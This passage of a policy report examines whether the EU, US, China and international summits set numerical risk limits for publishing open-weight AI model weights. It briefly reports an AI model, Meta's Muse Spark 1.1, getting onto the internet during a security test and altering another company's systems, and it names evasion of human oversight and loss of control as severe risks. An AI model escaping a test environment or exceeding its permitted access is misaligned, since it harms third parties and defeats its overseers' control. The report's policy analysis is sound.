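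| A company's own numerical limit on risk | If the company chooses one | If it combines probability and harm | Yes | No |

The last row comes closest. In addition to the capability tiers that the Code requires, a company could write into its Framework that it will not publish weights if doing so would raise the probability of a given harm by more than a stated amount. The AI Office could then hold the company to that figure, but could not apply it to anyone else.

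### Could the Code grow into a common number?

The best reason to expect convergence is that companies that sign now send the AI Office their unredacted tiers, estimates and margins, so the Office can see which are unusually lax and ask why. If it keeps rejecting margins below a certain size, that size becomes a common minimum, even if it is never written into law. US nuclear regulators also gathered risk estimates for years before they adopted goals.

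The Code's standard of care also rises as methods improve. Companies must estimate risk with methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most companies already do. A company can call a risk "moderate" today because nobody has a much better method. If models like SaferAI's became reliable, a verbal rating would be harder to defend, and numerical estimates could become common without any change to the Code's text.

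The Commission also has legal routes to a shared figure. Article 53 provides for a European harmonised standard, and companies that followed one would be presumed to comply. If the AI Office found the Code inadequate, the Commission could set common rules itself, according to the copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the text published by the Future of Life Institute, it can also approve the Code and give it general validity across the EU, but this would extend the current Code, which contains no number. There is also some political interest, since the Commission's president signed the September call for common standards.

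The Code's design is the first reason to doubt that the Office will set a numerical limit. The Code requires tiers based on capability and lets companies estimate risk in words, so the Office could make every company's tiers identical and still have no limit on risk. To set one, the Office would have to state the highest acceptable probability of a disaster and defend that figure with estimates that can differ by a factor of ten or more. A regulator facing a legal challenge would find a test score much easier to defend than such a figure. Ziosi and colleagues list deciding which risks to accept as one of the field's open problems.

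The Office is also understaffed. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's chairs wanted 100 in the safety unit. Three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims. Without that capacity, a common limit would mostly reward companies that produced low risk estimates.

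A strict numerical limit might also drive companies away from the Code, since signing is voluntary. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicts that the new powers will strain the already tense relations between the Commission and American AI companies.

Common capability tiers therefore look more likely than a common limit on risk. They would fit the current Code, and the Office could build them from tests that companies already run. They could lead to a risk limit if the Commission published the probability of harm that each tier was meant to prevent, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. The Code's chairs suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027, after nearly a year of enforcement by the Office.

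## The United States: monitoring, then an exemption from testing

No federal law lets American officials ask an open-weight developer to justify a release, as the EU's AI Office can. In 2024 a federal agency proposed a system for monitoring open models, with thresholds that would prompt the government to consider stepping in. Two years later the White House set up voluntary tests for the models best at hacking but, according to press reports, exempted open-weight models.

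### The 2024 proposal

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a study of powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried out the study. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, compares three policies: restricting the weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and leaving the models alone or promoting them.

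NTIA chose monitoring because it had too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Prohibiting releases would have made better evidence harder to collect, since researchers learn about open models by using them. NTIA also noted that restrictions could drive investment and talent abroad, and that the risks would persist if other countries kept releasing open models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

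For each danger, the government would maintain one or more indicators, each with a threshold, and a set of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to act on its surroundings, or social, such as how easily people can buy certain materials. When the indicators reached their thresholds, officials would consider intervening. They would restrict weights only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

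NTIA gave special importance to leading indicators of what open models will soon be able to do, because harm from published weights is hard to undo. One such indicator is what closed models can do today. NTIA called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* quotes 2024 estimates of about six months to a year and a half. AISI later found a gap of four to seven months for hacking.

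An appendix illustrates the system with the risk that AI helps someone make a weapon. One indicator is the education a person would need to use the model for this purpose, ranging from a specialised doctorate to an average adult's education. The other is how hard the materials are to get. If a model could guide someone with a specialised master's degree, and specialist suppliers sold the materials without legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If only people with doctorates could use the model and the materials were heavily regulated, officials would do nothing.

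The grid contains no probabilities or estimates of how many people with a master's degree would want to build the weapon, how often they would succeed or how many people they would kill. NTIA meant the grid as an illustration and left real thresholds to specialists, but it called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult".

President Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his new term (Mondaq, 2026), but part of the monitoring continued. CAISI, the successor to the institute that NTIA expected to test leading models, still compares Chinese open models, including GLM-5.2, with American ones. These comparisons provide the sort of evidence NTIA wanted, but without the thresholds and responses that were supposed to accompany it.

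### The June 2026 order

The new administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

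The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

This resembles one entry in NTIA's proposed system, with hacking ability as the indicator and early access as the response. But a developer cannot fail the test, because the order sets no level at which a model is too dangerous to release. The order doesn't mention open weights, and it states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or distributing models.

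### What the press reported in August

Officials discussed the finished framework with AI companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. The details come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would go through the tests. Benchmarks would determine which models qualify, but Ramkumar's sources warned that companies and the White House could interpret "state of the art" differently. The sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it.

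Ramkumar reported that American open-weight models were exempt. Officials told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt too, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three people gave Politico a similar account. The exemption is fairly credible because the three reports agree, although their sources may have attended the same meeting.

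The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. While the text is secret, officials can change the exemption without outsiders noticing.

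Even without an exemption, a threshold based on the state of the art would miss most open models. Suppose the best closed model scores 80 on a hacking test in April and the framework covers any model within five points of the best. By August an open model also scores 80, but the best closed model has reached 90, which raises the threshold to 85. The open model does not need testing, although a closed model with the same score did in April. A fixed threshold of 75 would have covered both.

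The exemption probably matters more for American open models than for Chinese ones. Chinese developers might not join a voluntary American programme anyway, and CAISI can test their models once the weights are out. An American company could give the government access before release, when a bad result could still change the decision to publish.

### Should the government test open models?

In July, American officials were considering measures to discourage companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The letter from more than 70 technology companies opposed such restrictions. The companies had a good argument that open models help competition and defence, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack on its servers. But their argument against prohibiting open models doesn't necessarily apply to testing them.

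Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this distinction. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that he opposes a general ban and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thinks a ban on Chinese models would achieve little, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, whatever their origin or license.

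Open models help defenders as well as attackers, but Amodei's main argument is that someone could use a sufficiently capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences would take years to build. This is a stronger reason for testing before release than the risk of hacking, where defenders can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Critics say Anthropic is trying to protect its business from cheaper competitors, which may be true but doesn't answer his argument.

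In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) also argues against the exemption. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt the new model from testing.

Testers can remove an open model's safeguards before measuring what the model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too.

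MacCarthy also answers the objection that nobody could enforce a ban on a model that failed testing. He points out that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach both. Enforcing a ban there would stop many casual users, but it would do less to stop a determined group, since people can pass weights directly to one another. A government that tests models before publication avoids much of this problem, but only for developers within its jurisdiction. MacCarthy therefore wants cooperation with China, and would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market.

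### Do fixed rules date too quickly?

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross objects to regulation itself. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted.

The history of earlier thresholds partly supports this. Biden's order limited NTIA's study partly by size, to models with at least tens of billions of parameters. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet the definition, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. A rule based on a hacking score could become outdated just as quickly.

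The objection is much weaker against a limit on risk. If a government capped how much a release may raise the yearly chance of a deadly attack, a more capable model would not make the cap obsolete. Analysts would have to estimate the risk again for each model, and officials would have to revise any test score derived from the limit. The NRC's safety goals have lasted since 1986 even though methods for estimating reactor risk have changed. The difficulty for AI is producing a credible estimate.

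Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would have a significant say in safety reviews. Such a body could probably update its rules faster than Congress, but the companies would help set their own limits. A risk limit from this body would pass the fourth test only if a government agency approved it.

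### Open releases in exchange for legal protection

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes more American open models, with independent checks. Leading AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Under the proposal, they would in return publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

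The institute is concerned that developers around the world increasingly build on Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads from Hugging Face, compared with 36.5% for American models. American releases are now irregular, and a schedule would let businesses plan around them.

Unlike the White House framework, the proposal makes release depend on passing an evaluation. But it also calls for models good enough to beat their Chinese rivals and safe enough to publish, and the institute admits that the range between these is narrow. If Chinese models became more dangerous, evaluators might feel pressure to accept more risk so that American releases could keep up. A numerical limit set in advance would make that concession visible, because someone would have to change the number.

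### Deaths and dollars in state law

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both use severity to define the disasters that developers must consider. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but does not specify a probability.

Three invented releases show what this leaves open:

| Release | Deaths per attack | Extra attacks per year | Expected extra deaths per year | More than 50 deaths in one attack? |
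|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| B | 60 | 0.05 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 20 | 10 | 200 | No |

Release B causes 30,000 times as many expected deaths as release A, yet both exceed the severity figure. One developer could accept a one-in-20 yearly chance and another could refuse one in a million. Release C is the most harmful by far, but none of its attacks counts unless it causes enough injuries or damage. To turn the definition into a risk limit, legislators would have to add a maximum probability and prohibit releases that exceed it.

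New York's legislature came closer to a release standard in 2025. Its original bill would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill did not specify what probability of such harm was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and made the act similar to California's, including the figure of 50 people.

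Both laws cover developers of open-weight models, but they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 100-billion-parameter model in the European example used 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU threshold but is only about an eighth of the American one. A capable open model could therefore fall outside both state laws. The heaviest duties depend on annual revenue, so they might not apply to a small company with a dangerous model.

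The duties for models above the threshold don't fit open weights very well. California lets a developer release a model and its report at the same time, so outsiders may see the evidence only when people are already downloading the weights. Developers must also report serious incidents, but they can't monitor what people do with a model on their own computers.

### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo review by independent organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions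 presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026).

This power could stop a company from publishing a model, but "imminent" is an awkward standard for open weights because the worst harm might come a year after release, once someone has retrained the model or connected it to new tools.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down. An open-weight developer can shut down its own service but not the copies on other people's computers. Unless the bill exempted those copies, it could effectively ban publishing the weights of advanced models, without requiring any estimate of the risk from a particular release.

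Senate negotiators from both parties discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Saxena wrote in September that the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December on a combined package. Trahan's office said the legislation would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that there is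 strong public interest in AI policy but no clear plan for legislation. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

### The four tests

No American measure passes all four tests:

| | A number? | Measures risk? | Covers open weights? | Officially adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's system of indicators | Left for specialists to choose | Only in part, since its example has no probabilities | Yes | No, NTIA only recommended it |
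| The "covered frontier model" threshold | Unknown, because the process is classified | No, it measures hacking ability | Reportedly not | Yes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | No, they give severity without probability | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Yes |
| "Imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act | No | Only in words | Probably, if the developer falls under the act | No, it is still a bill |

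The administration's latest initiative relies on companies to set standards. On 29 September Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Several of these companies publish weights, so the accord could influence open releases that the August framework reportedly exempts. But it has no penalties and doesn't specify what standards the auditors should use.

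Industry is also developing common measurements. On 1 December Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools built with Microsoft and other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The tools combine shared definitions of risk with tests and extra training to reduce the problems that the tests find. If developers adopted them widely, outsiders could compare open models more easily, but the test scores would still measure a model's behaviour rather than the probability of harm.

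At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies in the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. The published commitments concern monitoring and oversight and don't require a maximum acceptable risk, but if the January standards included one, Congress or a regulator could adopt that figure.

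## China: red lines and risk zones for open-weight models

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so a limit that did not bind them would leave much of the risk in place. The most detailed Chinese guidance on when to publish weights is the voluntary *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the consultancy Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published in November 2026. It adapts an earlier, general framework to models that nobody can monitor or withdraw after release, and it applies only to open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models, open or closed.

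### Why the bar is lower for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI ask developers to consider four dimensions of risk. "Deployment environment" is where and how people use a model, including the laws and oversight that apply. "Threat source" is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from criminals to operators who make mistakes. "Enabling capability" is what the model can do without additional safeguards, particularly at the steps that decide whether an attack succeeds. "Societal resilience" is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which is greater if, for example, DNA suppliers check what customers order. A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than the society can absorb.

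The developer of a closed model can assess the system as it will run, with refusals and monitoring in place. An open-weight developer has to assess the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by retraining them. Release also gives everyone the weights at once, so a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users who may be unable to do so themselves. Concordia AI and Z.AI conclude that an open model crosses the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

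They don't specify how much lower, but an invented example shows how the four dimensions could produce a figure. Suppose a regulator tolerates 0.1 extra successful attacks a year, and 200 groups each attempt one attack a year. The provider of a closed model blocks nine groups in ten, so 20 can use it. If the model raises each of those groups' chance of success by half a percentage point, it adds 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, which just meets the limit. If the developer published the weights, all 200 groups could use the model, and it would add 200 × 0.005 = 1 successful attack a year. To meet the limit, an open model could raise the chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the closed model's limit. If better defences stopped half of the extra attacks, both permitted figures would double.

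The framework contains no calculation of this kind. It recommends "a holistic judgment" across the four dimensions instead of a separate test for each, and accepts that developers with different risk tolerances will reach different conclusions about the same model.

The framework's resilience dimension does not specify which country's resilience should count. A model may be acceptable in a country with strong cyberdefences but not in one without them, and published weights reach both. A developer that considered only its home market could publish a model that does most of its damage abroad.

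### Green, yellow and red

The framework sorts models into three zones, which determine how a developer may release them:

| Zone | Level of risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone maliciously retrains the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted users, or offer the model as an online service |
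| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a red line | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate the model again |

Concordia AI and Z.AI describe their risk bands only in words, whereas Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used almost the same terms for bands it defined by yearly probabilities of death.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. Under the companion framework for AI models in general, developers manage yellow-zone risks by checking users' identities, filtering requests and controlling where the model runs. A developer loses all three controls once it publishes the weights, so it has to withhold the weights temporarily or permanently. The open-weight framework cites Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example, but it gives no measure of when defenders have had enough time to prepare.

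How thoroughly a developer should test an open model depends partly on how it compares with the best closed models. Open models that exceed them need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, those on a par need standard tests, and those well below need only lighter checks. An open model whose abilities stay the same could therefore qualify for lighter checks because closed models had improved. Small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, so Concordia AI and Z.AI ask developers to review the threshold periodically, but they don't say how often or cap the total increase.

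### What the red lines measure

The red lines come from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI published with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, in July 2026. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over AI. The open-weight framework adopts them without giving a probability or number of deaths for any. It omits loss of control from its own list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

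*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) introduced the idea of a yellow line. It proposed basic testing for models below the line and more rigorous checks for those above it. It also argued that scientists would first have to agree on the risks and on where the boundaries should be.

The first version of the Shanghai framework, from July 2025, had "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" as one of its biological red lines, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Developers were to check for this with two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. A pass mark on either would be a capability threshold rather than a limit on risk.

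Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the first version of the framework to leading models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line in any of seven areas, and none crossed a yellow line for hacking. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The hacking result is out of date because it predates GLM-5.3 by a year. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, several models had crossed a "key threshold" on Concordia's separate monitoring platform by August 2026.

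A regulator could use any figures in version 2.0 as a starting point. They would still fail the fourth test for an agreed limit, because a research institute and a consultancy, not a government, adopted them.

### Has anyone set a threshold for open weights?

Concordia AI and Z.AI write that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated". They cite *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a guide that the non-profit Partnership on AI published in July 2024. The guide is at most evidence that nobody had set such a threshold by mid-2024. It predates the EU's code of practice, both versions of the Shanghai framework and the Berkeley recommendations of March 2025.

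Whether the claim was still true in November 2026 depends on what counts as a risk threshold. If a capability threshold counts, the claim was out of date, because Raman and colleagues had already proposed one for models intended for open release, in a report that the open-weight framework cites elsewhere. Their threshold is halfway to the level of a human expert. If a threshold has to limit the probability and severity of harm, the claim fits the European and American measures, none of which sets such a limit for open weights. The evidence for this is the measures themselves, not the 2024 guide.

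### The official safety framework

China's official document is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drew it up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee released it on 14 September at the opening of a national cybersecurity week. A foreign ministry spokesperson described the framework's contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

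The committee acknowledges that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that no developer can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules. Official concern about the abuse of open-source models was already growing in the previous edition, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

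TC260 grades an AI system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, then matches safety measures to the grade. There are five grades, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. This method suits a hospital's diagnostic system better than open weights, because a developer about to publish a model doesn't know where or how widely people will use it. The grades also determine only which safety measures a system needs, and don't set a limit on risk above which it can't be released.

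The framework could still lead to something stricter. According to OhmyNews, it informs national standards, which shape industry rules and companies' own practice. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A similar standard for open-weight releases could include a numerical limit. TC260 has already committed to studying common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks.

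### Xi's speech and the export controls

Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants AI to be open but also secure and controllable, and has not decided how to balance these goals. President Xi Jinping's call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 led some observers to conclude that China would support open weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, before today's language models existed, and Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable.

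Before the speech, the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026). On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

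The exemption for public technology would protect people who share a model that has already been published. A developer publishing new weights might still need one of the simplified licences if the weights contain a listed technology. Chinese officials would then decide before publication whether to allow it, a power that neither the EU's AI Office nor the American government has. But the controls sort exports by type of technology, and a licence could depend on commercial or strategic value as easily as on danger, though the ministry says that preventing misuse is one of its aims.

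Legal scholars have suggested clearer rules. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would share it only within a strictly controlled group.

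Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, this would cover GLM-5.3 and probably most good programming models, because a model would be listed if it could help at all. A numerical limit would distinguish a model that helps slightly from one that helps a great deal.

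None of these measures passes the four tests. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework covers risk and open weights, but it sets no numerical limit and no government has adopted it. TC260's framework has official status but sets no maximum risk for a release. The export controls classify technologies and are still in draft. The scholars' tiers are only proposals.

### Would Beijing want a limit?

China's strongest reason to set a limit is its own exposure to attack. State security minister Chen Yixin warned in September that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Standard reports. Many more attackers could use an open model with similar abilities, whoever built it. Webster adds that a disaster involving a Chinese model could damage the country's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did. He also thinks a demonstration that AI can help create a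 new pathogen might persuade leaders to act.

Webster asked in August whether officials would tolerate the release of a model as capable as Mythos. About two weeks later, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which scored close to Mythos 5 on some hacking tests. Webster is confident that the government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so its inaction suggests that it considered the risk acceptable, or at least smaller than the benefits.

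China benefits considerably from open release. Cheung and Wang explain that Chinese companies have far less computing power than their American rivals, and that releasing models openly lets developers around the world improve them. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to published weights, and developing countries that build on Chinese models may also adopt Chinese technical standards.

Security is another argument for openness, because Chinese banks, government offices and the military can run a model offline on confidential data if they have its weights. But this is a weak reason to publish the weights worldwide, since the government could obtain the most dangerous models privately, much as Chen's top tier would allow.

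An engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little because few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. According to the open-weight framework, the risk from frontier models is likewise likely to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But attackers can rent computing power, and AISI estimated that a simulated attack with an open model would cost little, which suggests that price would not stop many of them.

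Beijing may also see little need to commit to a limit in advance. Chinese experts told Webster that American companies will probably encounter new dangers first, which would give officials time to block the next open release. That time is short because open models are only months behind, and it helps only if officials can recognise a dangerous model before its developer uploads the weights. They could block the release without a published number, by calling in the company or refusing a licence. A public limit would make such decisions more predictable for developers, but it would also leave the government less free to weigh each release against its industrial and diplomatic aims.

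China is therefore more likely to adopt restrictions by tier or by type of technology than a numerical limit on risk. Such restrictions would fit the scholars' proposals and the draft export controls, and officials could tighten them after an incident without first agreeing on how much harm is acceptable.

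## From the Seoul promise to the Bridgetown call: governments and shared thresholds

If only one country stops its developers from publishing dangerous weights, people there can still download similar models from another. A limit would therefore work best as an international agreement. In Seoul in May 2024, governments said they would work on thresholds for severe AI risk. They have not published any since, although leaders issued three new appeals for common standards or tests in autumn 2026.

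### What ministers agreed to do

The Seoul meeting came six months after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to "identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from a frontier model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They aimed to develop proposals in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

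The ministers' statement was weaker than the publicity suggested. In a press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government said countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers did not call the thresholds "shared", and they could have met their ambition by producing proposals that nobody adopted.

They named several criteria for assessing a model's risk:

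- its capabilities, limitations and propensities
- its safeguards, including how well they withstand deliberate attack
- foreseeable uses and misuses
- where and how people deploy it, including any larger system it becomes part of
- its reach
- other relevant risk factors

The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight. The ministers attached no probability or number of deaths to either.

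The statement does not mention open weights, but it covers frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which would include models that anyone can download. Reach and the strength of safeguards are also two of the main differences between open and closed releases.

The phrase "absent appropriate mitigations" is harder to apply. The developer of a closed model that crossed such a threshold could add monitoring to reduce the risk. For an open model, the only adequate mitigation might be to withhold the weights. Governments would have had to decide whether crossing the threshold meant adding safeguards or not publishing the model.

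The United States signed the statement. China took part in the summit in person but is not among the signatories.

### The companies' half of the bargain

The day before, Britain and South Korea had announced voluntary promises from 16 companies, which are reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Several of the companies publish model weights, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the 16.

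Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

The companies could define their thresholds by capability, by an estimate of risk, by safeguards or by the setting in which people use the model. One company could choose a score on a hacking test and another a yearly probability of disaster, and nobody could tell which was stricter. The commitments mention weights only in a pledge to protect unreleased or proprietary ones. Publishing weights presumably counts as deploying a model, but the companies did not define "deploying".

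The companies also said their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements their home governments had joined, so they would have been committed to any limit those governments agreed on. Because governments had not agreed on one, the companies had only their own thresholds to follow.

### Paris, New Delhi and the OECD

Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) urged the countries attending to take the first steps towards standardised international risk thresholds. The French hosts had broader aims. The summit's statement, which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office published as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), gives priority to wider access to AI, competition, jobs and the environment, but not to thresholds. One of its guiding principles is to focus on "open AI models" as a way to spread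 the technology's benefits.

Transformer's article *Leaked* criticized a draft of the statement for building on none of the commitments from earlier summits, including the one on thresholds. The date ministers had set in Seoul passed without a shared threshold.

Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris : 61 pays, sans les États-Unis* puts the number of first signatories on 11 February 2025 at 61 countries, while The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) puts it at 58. Both include China and report that the United States and Britain did not sign. US Vice President J.D. Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

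The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, held a separate public consultation in 2024 on how to set thresholds for advanced AI. It gathered opinions but did not set a limit. The OECD also runs the voluntary reporting system that the G7 group of large economies launched in early 2025. According to MLex, speakers at the Paris summit thought companies' responses to earlier commitments had been patchy, but that the G7 was at least standardising the questions. Standard questions make it easier to compare companies' thresholds, even if every threshold is different.

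At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States joined the main statement, which the host government published a day late to attract more signatures. But the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," Aletihad (2026) reports. Dawn (2026) describes commitments on retraining workers and on energy-efficient AI, but none on a maximum level of risk. It quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential".

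### The Call for Control

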